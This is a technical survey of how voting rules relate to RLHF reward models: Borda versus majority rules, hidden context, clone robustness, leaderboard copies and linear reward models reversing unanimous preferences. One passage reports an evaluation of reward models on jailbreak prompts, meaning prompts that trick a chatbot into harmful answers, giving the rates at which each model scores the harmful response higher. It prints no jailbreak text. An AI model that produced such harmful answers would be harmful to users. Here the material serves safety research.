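| | True ballots | Predicted ballots (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 51 | 46.9 |
| Prefer A to C | 51 | 54.8 |
| Prefer B to C | 100 | 90.0 |
| Borda score of A | 102 | 101.8 |
| Borda score of B | 149 | 143.1 |
| Borda score of C | 49 | 55.2 |

In the predicted votes, the majority for A over B usually becomes a majority for B over A. The 51 people who prefer A rank B immediately below it, so a single small error reverses the pair, and about five of their predicted votes go to B. The 49 who prefer B rank A two places lower, so only about one of their predicted votes goes to A. B beats A in 87% of predicted elections, A beats B in 6%, and the rest are ties. Copeland, Schulze and every other rule that follows majorities will therefore usually return B≻A≻C, although the people's own majorities give A≻B≻C. An error rate of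 just over 2% on neighbouring alternatives is enough to reverse the average result between A and B.

More voters make this worse. Random errors usually cancel in a large electorate, but here one side is more likely to lose votes, so the average falls on the wrong side of 50%. With 10,000 people split in the same proportions, the reversal is almost certain. It doesn't require a razor-thin majority either, since at 90% accuracy A would lose its lead on average even if 54% of voters truly supported it.

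Kahng and colleagues prove a general version using a profile of the same shape. For any φ above 0 and any three or more alternatives, some large electorates decide every pair by a wide margin (a fixed share of the voters), yet the predicted majorities form a different ranking with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Every pairwise-majority-consistent rule then gets at least one pair wrong.

The Borda ranking in the table did not change. A small error moves an alternative by one place, which changes its score by one point out of the many it collects, whereas in a majority contest the same error can transfer a whole vote. Large errors are rare. The probability that an alternative moves up by s or more places on a ballot is at most φ^s/(1 − φ), and the same bound applies to moving down. With φ = 1/9, the bound for three places is about 0.15%. From this, Kahng and colleagues prove that if the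 average Borda scores of two alternatives differ by enough, the probability that their order is reversed shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

The theorem doesn't apply to three alternatives because the gap it requires is too large, but that case is simple to work out directly. With φ = 1/9, an alternative's expected score per voter is 0.121 + 0.879 × its true score, so the expected scores are always in the same order as the true scores, however close those are. With four or more alternatives, the relationship is no longer linear, and the expected scores can put close alternatives in the wrong order.

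The theorem was written for settings like the food system, which ranks hundreds of recipients. Kahng and colleagues also simulated 100 voters and 40 alternatives. They saw no reversals with φ at 0.3 or below, and with more noise, reversals became rarer as the score gap widened. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, conjectures that Borda best preserves outcomes when votes are randomly corrupted, within a class of fair rules that never elect an alternative that loses every head-to-head contest. He proves this for three alternatives when the corrupted votes are almost unrelated to the originals, which is much more noise than a useful prediction would have.

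Even so, B is not necessarily the right answer. Someone who believes that the majority should prevail will say that Borda reliably returns the wrong winner, and Kahng and colleagues caution that their two theorems are not directly comparable, because Borda gaps and majority margins measure different things. Borda tolerates prediction errors, but adding a paraphrase can change its winner. Schulze is unaffected by paraphrases, but small prediction errors can change its winner. Borda therefore looks safer for a fixed list of food pantries, but the case for it is less clear for drafts from a language model, where near-copies are common.

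### How accurate the predictions are

Kahng and colleagues put the food system's accuracy at about 90%, higher than the 83% average that *WeBuildAI* reports on new comparisons. Both figures average over easy and hard pairs, so accuracy is probably lower than either figure for recipients ranked close together.

Language models can predict how a person would vote on questions they have never considered. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, fine-tuned six models on choices that Brazilians had made between pairs of policies in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted new choices better than a rule that assumed everyone backs every proposal of the candidate on their side. That rule is easy to beat because it gives one ballot to everyone on the left and another to everyone on the right. Adding predicted answers to a random sample of real ones also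 gave a better estimate of the participants' overall preferences than the sample alone. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. However, larger models are not always better. Tessler and colleagues found that their small fine-tuned system outperformed a prompted version of the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Average accuracy doesn't show whose preferences a model gets wrong. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) reviews evidence that language models can predict the answers of majority groups better than those of minorities, and that detailed personal information reduces this bias. The Mallows model assumes that errors are independent and equally likely for everyone. If a model tends to guess the most common opinion when it lacks information, Borda's tolerance of random noise won't help. Suppose the model predicts 84 of the 100 chatbot ballots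 perfectly but gives 16 of the 49 dissenters the majority's ranking, A≻B≻C. A's Borda score rises from 102 to 134 and B's falls from 149 to 133, so A wins under Borda too.

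## Training one reward model on pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons, so there are no individual ballots to count. Under idealised conditions, the fitted scores still rank the responses as a Borda count would.

### Why the scores follow Borda

We consider one prompt with a fixed list of responses, and assume the developer has enough data to know exactly P(a≻b), the share of people who prefer a to b, for every pair. We also assume that every pair is compared equally often and that the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others.

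Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing a response whose reward is t higher. Training minimises

L(r) = −Σ P(a≻b) · ln σ(r(a) − r(b))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs, so each pair contributes one term for a≻b and one for b≻a. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every reward is zero. The derivative with respect to r(a) is the sum, over all other responses b, of σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a≻b). Setting it to zero gives

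Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a≻b)   (both sums over b ≠ a)

The right-hand side is the average number of responses that a person ranks below a, which is a's Borda count divided by the number of voters. The left-hand side is the model's prediction of that average. Training therefore adjusts the rewards until every response's predicted Borda count equals its actual one.

A response with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward. Adding ½ to both sides, as if each response also tied with itself, turns the left-hand side into f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all responses c, including a. Since f is the same for every response and increases with t, r(a) is greater than r(b) exactly when a's Borda score is greater than b's.

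Sometimes the loss has no minimum. For example, if everybody agrees that a is the best response, raising r(a) always improves the fit. Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty on large rewards, (k/2) · Σ r(a)², with k a small positive number. The penalty adds k · r(a) to the left-hand side of the equation. The left-hand side still increases with r(a), so the proof still holds.

In the chatbot example, 51 people rank A≻B≻C and 49 rank B≻C≻A. Fitting the model gives rewards of 0.71 for the balanced answer B, 0 for the partisan answer A and −0.80 for the refusal C. (Only the gaps matter, so we can set A's reward to 0.)

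| | Actual share | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 51% | 33% |
| Prefer A to C | 51% | 69% |
| Prefer B to C | 100% | 82% |

No set of three rewards can reproduce all three actual shares. The fitted model is off by 18 percentage points on each pair, but the errors cancel when each option's shares are added up. For example, A's two shares total 102% in both columns. The model puts B first and predicts that two thirds of people prefer B to A, although a majority prefers A.

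The result also depends on all pairs coming up equally often. If the developer in this example compared A with B more than 24.5 times as often as A with C or B with C, the fitted model would rank A first. The choice of pairs to show annotators is therefore part of the voting rule. The proof still works when some responses are more common than others, provided the developer draws both members of each pair independently from the same pool. Halpern and colleagues show that the rewards then follow a modified Borda score, the probability that a response beats a random draw from the pool, so common responses count for more as opponents.

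### Hidden context

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation that sets predicted totals equal to actual totals to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. If everyone plays everyone else equally often, ranking players by fitted strength gives the same order as ranking them by number of wins. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the equation in 1952, and Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in roughly its present form in 2009.

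Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF with *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, instructions, private information and momentary lapses. They prove that the reward model ranks responses by a Borda count over the hidden context, whatever it is. If one person answers differently when tired, for example, the tired and rested versions count as two voters.

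They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so the reward model learns to leave the grant out. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of students and 10 to the other 20%. Its average value is then 1.2, but it wins only 20% of comparisons.

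Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score is an average of percentiles. The score of an alternative a is the share of alternatives that a person values less than a, averaged over everyone, so only the order of each person's utilities matters. Doubling the utilities of the 51 who prefer A changes the winner from B to A when a system averages utilities, but it makes no difference to a pooled reward model, as long as people always choose the response they prefer. This stops a few people with extreme preferences from dominating the result, but it also ignores the low-income students' greater need. (A later section discusses the strength of preferences.) Under mild conditions, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every alternative.

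They also fitted a reward model to artificial data where the two rankings differ. The alternatives were the numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility equalled the number. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, depending on a coin toss that was not in the reward model's input. Average utility equals the number throughout, so 1 ranks highest by that measure. But the learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which drops sharply at 0.8. An alternative just below 0.8 beats 90% of the others on average, while the alternative at 1 beats only 55%, because half the time its utility is zero.

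A second experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot comparisons from Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one half of the data and the less harmful response in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each jailbreak was paired with a safe response and a harmful one.

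| Reward model | Scores the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, predicts a range of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number, and the test used a score near the bottom of that distribution. A response that is helpful but harmful has a wide distribution, so it gets a low score. The experiment is good evidence that pooling hides a conflict between the two instructions. It is weaker evidence about Borda, since many other ways of compromising between the two would also have given a rate between 3.7% and 52.4%.

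### What the Borda ranking keeps and gives up

A reward model that satisfies the assumptions of the proof has all the properties of the Borda count, including unanimity and monotonicity. It never gives the highest reward to a response that loses every head-to-head contest. Such a response wins less than half of its comparisons on average, and the top response always wins at least half.

These guarantees depend on being able to set each response's score independently of the others. Real reward models compute scores from features, and Ge and colleagues note that no linear reward model can reproduce the Borda count in general. The next section shows that even unanimity can then fail.

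The Borda count violates *majority consistency*, the requirement that a response that more than half of voters rank first wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red≻green≻blue and three rank blue≻red≻green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so a model trained on their answers would favour red, even though three of the five like blue best.

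Larger majorities can lose too. Suppose a share x of voters rank a first and b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. With m responses, b wins whenever x is below (m − 1)/m, which is two thirds with three responses and 90% with ten. Because the response most voters rank first can lose, Borda count also violates *Condorcet consistency*, which requires the Condorcet winner to come first.

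Whether this is a fault depends on what the ranking is for. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over deeply supported ones. It selects compromises and ranks polarising responses lower. Critics object that it ranks bland responses above distinctive ones. Many developers would probably want compromises from a chatbot that answers divisive political questions, but blandness is a more serious problem in one that writes poems.

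### What changes with majority labels

Some developers train only on the majority's label for each pair, which changes the rule to Copeland's. In the equation above, P(a≻b) becomes 1 if most people prefer a and 0 if most prefer b, so the right-hand side becomes a's Copeland score. The rest of the proof is unchanged. It needs the penalty on large rewards because a response that wins all its contests would otherwise have an infinite reward. In the chatbot example, A now comes first, because the 51–49 result between A and B counts as much as the 100–0 result between B and C.

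Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, call this method Copeland RLHF and prove that it satisfies unanimity, majority consistency, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency if every voter gives a complete ranking. *Differential Voting* (2026) develops the general idea that choosing a loss function means choosing a voting rule, if the reward model is flexible enough to represent the rule's ranking.

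Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF has some of these properties in practice. Labels are expensive, so developers usually pay for only one per pair. Xiao and colleagues therefore assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair, though different annotators may compare different pairs. Every P(a≻b) in the dataset is then 0 or 1, so Borda and Copeland scores coincide, and the reward model satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. They use this to explain why RLHF works well despite appearing to violate basic axioms.

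But the majorities in this theorem are majorities of the recorded labels, and each consists of a single person. Suppose we draw a random annotator from the 100 people for each of the three pairs. The partisan answer A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%. B wins both of its own 49% of the time. In the remaining 25%, the labels form a cycle, and the model gives all three responses the same score. So the population's Condorcet winner comes first in only about a quarter of datasets, although the theorem holds in all of them.

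Reward models also generalise across prompts. If a model treats a thousand political questions as alike, and each has one label comparing a partisan answer with a balanced one, about 510 labels will favour the partisan answer and 490 the balanced one. This recreates the original 51–49 split, so the Borda result applies again. The theorem therefore seems a weak explanation of RLHF's success with divided populations.

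Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", a by-product of tight labelling budgets. They also prove that unanimity can fail under the same assumption, because a single annotator may give cyclic answers. If the only labels are a≻b, b≻c and c≻a, every recorded comparison of a and b favours a, but the model gives them equal scores. Xiao and colleagues recommend Copeland RLHF for developers who collect several labels per pair, and say its main limitation is the cost of the extra labels.

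### Near-duplicate responses

The Borda score of a response depends on the responses it is compared with, so adding responses can change the ranking. In the previous section's example, adding a paraphrase of the partisan answer made that answer win. Adding a paraphrase of a response that nobody expects to win can have the same effect.

Suppose a different group of 100 people judges the same three responses. Of these, 40 rank B≻A≻C, 35 rank A≻C≻B, 20 rank B≻C≻A and 5 rank A≻B≻C. Then P(A≻B) = 0.4, P(A≻C) = 0.8 and P(B≻C) = 0.65. The table gives the average win rates of A and B before and after somebody adds C′, a reworded refusal that people judge exactly as they judge C.

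| | Against the original responses | With C′ added |
|---|---|---|
| A (takes a side) | (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.600 | (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.667 |
| B (balanced) | (0.6 + 0.65)/2 = 0.625 | (0.6 + 0.65 + 0.65)/3 = 0.633 |

At first, B's fitted reward is 0.07 higher than A's. Adding the second refusal puts A ahead by 0.11, even though nobody has changed their mind and 60% of people still prefer B to A. This happens because A beats refusals more often than B does, and there are now two refusals instead of one.

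Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common in reward modelling too. The number of refusals among the candidate responses may then depend on how the developer sampled them, and that number affects the learned rewards as if it were evidence of what people want.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define the property that is missing. They represent each response as a point in space, for example by using a language model to convert the text into a vector of numbers (an embedding), so that similar responses are close together. A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Whenever we add a new response within ε of an existing one,

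- the new response and the one it resembles get rewards within δ of each other, and
- no existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

The definition assumes that the data reflect the population's true preferences before and after the addition. It is stricter than independence of clones in voting theory because it applies to every reward, while the voting version restricts only who wins.

Standard Bradley–Terry training does not have this property. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with an example in which annotators fall into three groups, of 40%, 30% and 30%, and adding an exact copy of one response changes which response has the highest Borda score. An exact copy is at distance zero, so the counterexample works however small ε is.

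Developers could merge exact copies before training, but this would not make the method robust. Merging similar responses requires a cut-off, and moving a response slightly across it would still change the rewards suddenly.

### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

Procaccia and colleagues instead give each response a weight. Imagine picking a point at random from the whole space of possible responses and finding the nearest candidate. The weight w(a) is the probability that the nearest candidate is a. A response with many close neighbours gets a small weight, and an isolated one gets a large weight. The new loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses:

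L(r) = −Σ w(a) · w(b) · P(a≻b) · ln σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (k/2) · Σ w(a) · r(a)²

If we set the derivative to zero as before, w(a) cancels, and the reward model ranks responses by the weighted win rate Σ w(b) · P(a≻b), again counting a as tied with itself. A response's weight therefore only determines how much it counts as an opponent, and does not lower its own reward.

In the example with two refusals, suppose A, B and C each start with a weight of one third, and C and C′ then split C's third between them. Beating both refusals now counts as much as beating the single refusal did before. The win rates against other responses return to 0.600 for A and 0.625 for B, so B stays ahead.

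A candidate and its near copy need not split the weight evenly. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three candidates at corners of a square whose sides have length 1. The candidate at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. If we add a candidate at (0.9, 1), the new candidate gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone. This increase shrinks as the copy gets closer to the original.

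The weighted method has been proved robust to approximate clones if each annotator's reward changes only gradually with the distance between responses. When the candidates are spread evenly, the weights are equal and the method gives the same result as standard training. We can also read the method's result as an estimate of what standard training would produce if annotators had compared every possible response, with each missing response represented by its nearest candidate.

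The developer also has to choose an embedding, a measure of distance and a space of possible responses, and Halpern and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only relative to these choices. Many embeddings place "the vaccine is safe" and "the vaccine is not safe" close together, although people would judge them very differently. The weighted loss could then treat two opposed answers as near-copies and give both too little weight as opponents. The choice of space matters as well, because an eccentric response in an empty region gets a large weight even if hardly anyone would write it. A developer who uses this method no longer has to remove duplicates but must decide what counts as similar, and different decisions could produce different collective rankings.

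Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but descriptions that mentioned art had the highest after near-copies were added. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards with both datasets. This supports the theory even though each response appeared in only one comparison, whereas the proofs assume many comparisons for every pair. But the annotators weren't real people, and Procaccia and colleagues caution that real answers to this prompt may not divide so neatly by topic. They leave open how often near-copies cause trouble in practice. Maximal lotteries, which a later section explains,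 are robust to exact copies, but adding a near-copy can still change them.

### Copies on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards for AI models use the same statistical method. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. The alternatives are whole models, and the companies that make them decide how many to enter.

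*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can benefit from submitting copies of its model even when all voters share the same underlying preferences. Each copy gets its own random sample of votes, and the company benefits from whichever copy is luckiest. Unlike the Borda effect, this advantage disappears with unlimited votes. But Arena typically has only tens to hundreds of votes per pair of models, and the margins are small. At the time of the paper, the top model beat the one in 20th place just 58% of the time.

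One proposal is to ask each company to rank its own models. If the fitted scores contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores, so a copy that scores high by chance brings no benefit. With s votes per pair, a company that does anything other than enter each distinct model once can gain at most an amount proportional to 1/√s.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tests a different remedy against companies that choose their entries strategically. It replaces the usual Borda points with harmonic ones, which give 1 point for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on, so the difference between low places matters much less. With harmonic points, the largest boost a model could get fell from 15 places to 8, but the ranking also changed when nobody was manipulating it.

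## Unanimous preferences that a trained reward model reverses

The unanimity guarantee in the previous section assumed that training can change each response's score independently. In a real reward model, the same parameters produce every score, so a change that improves the fit on one comparison can worsen the fit on another. The trained model can therefore rank response A below response B even though everyone in the data prefers A.

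### Scores that share parameters

Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. As before, a response with features x has reward θ·x, and each voter ranks the responses by their own θ. The collective ranking must also come from a single θ. A ranking is *feasible* if some θ produces it without ties.

With few features, most rankings are not feasible. Suppose the only feature of the three chatbot answers is how committal they are, with 0 for the refusal (C), 1 for the balanced answer (B) and 2 for the partisan answer (A). A positive θ gives A≻B≻C and a negative θ gives C≻B≻A. No θ puts the balanced answer first, so one feature cannot represent the 49 people who rank B≻C≻A. A second feature makes more rankings feasible, but still only a small fraction when there are many responses. With ten responses, rotating θ through a full circle swaps each of the 45 pairs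 twice, so at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are feasible.

Ge and colleagues assume that the features are rich enough to make each voter's ranking feasible. The majority ranking can still be infeasible, and they apply pairwise majority consistency only when it is feasible.

The linear model corresponds to one way to build a reward model, which is to remove the last layer of a pretrained language model and train a linear score on the remaining features. Halpern and colleagues treat it as a special case that is convenient to analyse, and note that developers often train the features too.

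Training minimises

Σ n(a≻b) · ℓ(r(b) − r(a))

where n(a≻b) is the number of voters who prefer a to b, and ℓ is the penalty function. For Bradley–Terry, ℓ(t) = ln(1 + e^t). Ge and colleagues prove that the trained model can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Their theorem applies to every ℓ that is strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, as long as ℓ falls below ℓ(0) somewhere. (Otherwise θ = 0 would always be optimal.) It therefore covers the hinge and exponential losses as well. Asking people more questions would not help, because the theorem already assumes a complete ranking from every voter.

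### One voter and a limit on θ

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use an example with only one voter to explain why training can get a unanimous preference wrong. Suppose the two features are detail and politeness, measured relative to response b. The voter has θ = (0.5, 1), so politeness counts twice as much as detail. Response a is much more detailed than b, while c is slightly less detailed and slightly more polite. Suppose also that training may only use vectors θ of length 1.

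| Response | Features | Voter's score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The voter ranks a≻c≻b, but the trained model ranks a≻b≻c. The model uses θ = (0.998, 0.055), which puts almost no weight on politeness. This θ has a total penalty of 1.34 over the three pairs. The voter's own vector, shortened to length 1, has a penalty of 1.68, and every θ of length 1 that ranks c above b has a penalty of more than 1.49.

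The reversal happens because c and b are so similar. No θ of length 1 can separate their scores by more than 0.14, so getting this pair right can reduce its penalty only from 0.69 (a tie) to 0.62. For the pair a and b, the penalty can fall from 0.69 to 0.31. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on θ to a budget that is best used on long differences between responses, or on directions that many comparisons share.

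Without the limit, the reversal disappears. Multiplying the voter's own θ by 100 puts c ahead of b by 5 points and a ahead of b by 50, which makes all three penalties close to zero, while any θ that reversed a pair would have a penalty of at least 0.69 on that pair.

### How disagreement creates the limit

Standard training does not require θ to have length 1, but disagreement among voters also limits its length. If 80% of voters prefer a to b, the score gap that fits best is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A larger gap fits worse because the penalty for contradicting the other 20% grows faster than the penalty for the 80% shrinks. When the disputed pairs differ in enough directions, θ cannot grow in any direction without widening some disputed gap too far.

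We can see the result in an example with four responses and 100 people, which adapts the construction in Ge and colleagues' proof. Eighty people have θ = (1, 3), and twenty have θ = (−1, 0). Response c′ is a near-copy of c.

| Response | Features | Score for the 80 | Score for the 20 | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 1.70 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 1.16 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.04) | 0.02 | 0.1 | −0.03 |
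| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two groups disagree about every pair except c′ and c, where all 100 people prefer c′. Bradley–Terry training gives θ ≈ (0.54, 0.61), which ranks c above c′ and predicts that only 49% of people prefer c′. The model also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the 80-person group's ranking, a≻b≻c′≻c, is feasible and agrees with the majority on every pair.

Ge and colleagues' original construction has six responses, three of them near-copies of the others. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof contains an incorrect but correctable value of θ. The proof gives the larger group the vector (1, 1), but people with that vector would prefer c to c′. A vector with more weight on the second feature, such as (1, 3) here, corrects the example.

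With two features, a reversal requires at least four responses. If there are only three and they don't lie on a line, two features can produce any score gaps between them, so the guarantee from unrestricted training applies. In general, d features can produce any score gaps between d + 1 responses, unless the responses happen to lie in fewer than d dimensions. Real reward models have thousands of features, but they use the same parameters to score responses to every prompt, so the responses greatly outnumber the features.

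### Rules that look only at majorities

Training on the majority's label for each pair, which the previous section linked to Copeland's rule, solves half of the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that it restores pairwise majority consistency. If the majority ranking is feasible, scaling up a θ that produces it brings the total penalty as close to zero as we like, while any other ranking has a penalty of at least ℓ(0) on some pair.

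But they also prove that no linear rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the winner of each majority contest. Copeland's rule satisfies both axioms when scores are unrestricted, so the difficulty comes entirely from requiring scores to be linear in the features.

The proof uses four features and nine responses. For each feature, one response has the value 1 and another has −1, and both have 0 on the other three features. The ninth response is a compromise with 1/5 on all four. Its score is one fifth of the sum of the four weights in θ, which is at most 4/5 of the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight responses always scores exactly that largest absolute weight, so every nonzero θ ranks something above the compromise. More generally, a response whose features are a weighted average of other responses' features can never score higher than all of them, which is a drawback in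 a method that is supposed to favour compromises.

Suppose there are five voters, and majorities prefer the compromise to each of its eight rivals. For each rival, Ge and colleagues construct a set of ballots that produces exactly these majorities and on which all five voters prefer the compromise to that rival. A rule that depends only on majorities must return the same ranking for all eight sets of ballots. Whichever rival that ranking places above the compromise, all five voters prefer the compromise to that rival in one of the sets.

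A rule that uses more information about the votes can still reverse a unanimous preference. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments, and with unrestricted scores it never reverses a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues study the linear Kemeny rule, which is restricted to feasible rankings, and give an example with six voters and 20 responses. The features link seven groups of comparisons so that every θ must get at least one group wrong. One group contains a single pair, on which all six voters agree, so reversing it adds six contradictions. Each of the other groups has three pairs, on which five of the six voters agree, so reversing it adds 12, from 3 to 15. The linear Kemeny rule therefore reverses the unanimous pair.

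### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both axioms, which they call *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. It works as follows:

1. List every unanimous preference as a constraint.
2. Go through the responses in order of their Copeland scores, and give first place to the first one that some θ can put on top while respecting all the constraints.
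3. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue to the bottom.

Each check is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. It searches for a θ with r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 for every pair where a must rank above b. In the example with 100 people, the Copeland scores of a, b, c′ and c are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and θ = (1, 3) produces that order, so the rule returns it.

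The rule satisfies unanimity by construction. It satisfies pairwise majority consistency because it returns Copeland's ranking if that ranking is feasible, and Copeland's ranking equals the majority ranking whenever a majority ranking exists. Ge and colleagues also prove that a response most voters rank first comes first, and that moving the winner up on a voter's ballot never makes it lose.

These guarantees assume that every voter's own ranking is feasible, meaning that some θ produces it. Any one voter's θ then respects all the unanimous preferences, so a solution exists. Without this assumption, there may be no θ that respects them all, and Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule then cannot even choose a candidate for first place. The assumption is also difficult to check without asking people for complete rankings.

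The rule needs only the unanimous preferences and the direction of each majority, not complete rankings. Developers could estimate these from a sample, or from individual preference models like those in the food donation system. The number of linear programs grows with the square of the number of responses and could reach about 500,000 for 1,000 responses. The rule also lacks *separability*, which means that two groups that separately produce the same ranking can produce a different one together. Many values of θ can produce the same ranking of the listed responses but place a new response differently, so the axioms don't determine how the model will generalise.

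### Larger models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that making the reward model more flexible by adding parameters doesn't fix the problem, at least for two families of models. In one family, the reward can be a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, while voters still have linear preferences. Bradley–Terry training can still violate both axioms, even with two features and three voters.

Their proof starts with two responses at the same point. They calculate the best-fitting scores for all the responses, assuming the model could choose any scores as long as these two were equal. They then place the other responses so that −x − y, where x and y are the two features, gives exactly those scores. They use enough responses that no other polynomial of the permitted degree fits as well. Finally, they slightly raise both features of one of the two tied responses. Two of the voters care only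 about x and the third only about y, so all three prefer the response that moved. But −x − y gives that response a lower score than the other, and if the move is small enough, the trained polynomial stays close enough to −x − y to do the same.

The same method works for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. For every width of at least two, unanimity can fail when the size of the network's weights is capped at some value. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that similar results hold for deeper networks and for transformers, the networks behind language models.

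These theorems show that for any fixed model in these families, one can construct a dataset on which the trained model reverses a unanimous preference. The construction needs 8 responses for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For networks, it needs 27 responses at width 2 and about 1.5 million at width 100. But a developer who already has a dataset can always choose a model flexible enough to fit it, so the theorems are weak evidence that large reward models often reverse unanimous preferences on the data developers have.

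Separately, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the pooled preferences may not fit any single score, even if the features are expressive enough to preserve every distinction between responses. One reason is majority cycles, which the next section covers.

### Choosing the comparisons

Developers can also change the data. In the linear model, a comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' features. The direction of that difference determines who prefers which response, and its length affects how strongly the comparison influences training.

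Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a trained linear reward preserves unanimous preferences if the differences between the compared responses' feature vectors cover all directions uniformly and have the same length. At least two voters must have distinct preference directions, and the loss must meet mild conditions that Bradley–Terry satisfies. The guarantee also covers pairs of responses that never appeared in the data.

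In such data, a voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that voter's vector. If a trained θ reversed a preference that all voters share, it could be tilted in the direction they all favour, without changing its length, so that it moved closer to every voter's vector. This would lower every voter's contribution to the loss, so the original θ could not have been optimal.

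Developers can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length, which doesn't change anyone's preference. Making the directions uniform is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Both conditions matter, and Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with uniform directions in which unanimity fails because the lengths vary. The theorem also assumes a continuous spread of comparisons, and it is an open question how many real comparisons would be enough.

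Pairwise majority consistency can fail even in this ideal setting, although Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable there. Suppose 51 people share one vector and 49 share another. If the comparisons cover every direction, the axiom requires θ to point in exactly the same direction as the majority's vector. If two people in the majority switched to the other vector, θ would have to switch too. Many developers would probably prefer a direction between the two.

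### Allowing small corrections

Nasipuri and colleagues accept the data as they are and relax the reward model instead. Each response gets its own correction, called slack:

r(c) = θ·x_c + s_c

Their method minimizes the total absolute slack needed to put the preferred response ahead by at least a margin g on every unanimous pair and every majority pair. If the majorities form a cycle, the method drops enough majority pairs to break it, but never a unanimous pair. Each weight in θ must stay between −1 and 1. This is a linear program that has a solution for every set of preferences, because slack alone can produce any ranking.

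This also bounds the slack. If θ is zero and the scores of m responses are spaced g apart around zero, the total slack is g · m²/4 (rounding m²/4 down), so the optimum is at most that. For some datasets, it is at least half that. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the total stays below a constant if g is at most about 1/m², though this mostly reflects how small that margin is.

Slack can't correct a response that was not in the data, so for new responses a developer must rely on θ alone, which carries no guarantee. The θ with the least slack may not have the fewest reversals. In one of the paper's examples, with a single voter, a single feature and four responses, the θ with the least slack reverses four of the voter's six preferences, while a θ with the opposite sign reverses only two. A second version of the method therefore adds a penalty whenever θ alone falls short of the margin on a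 pair. A heavier penalty tends to reduce the reversals and increase the slack. The slack cannot exceed (g + D√d) · m²/4, where D is the largest distance between the features of two compared responses.

They tested both versions on the Machine Deliberation data, a set of rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments. Each trial used 500 questions. Five people ranked four statements on each question, and each statement had 768 features. The table shows how often θ alone reversed a preference.

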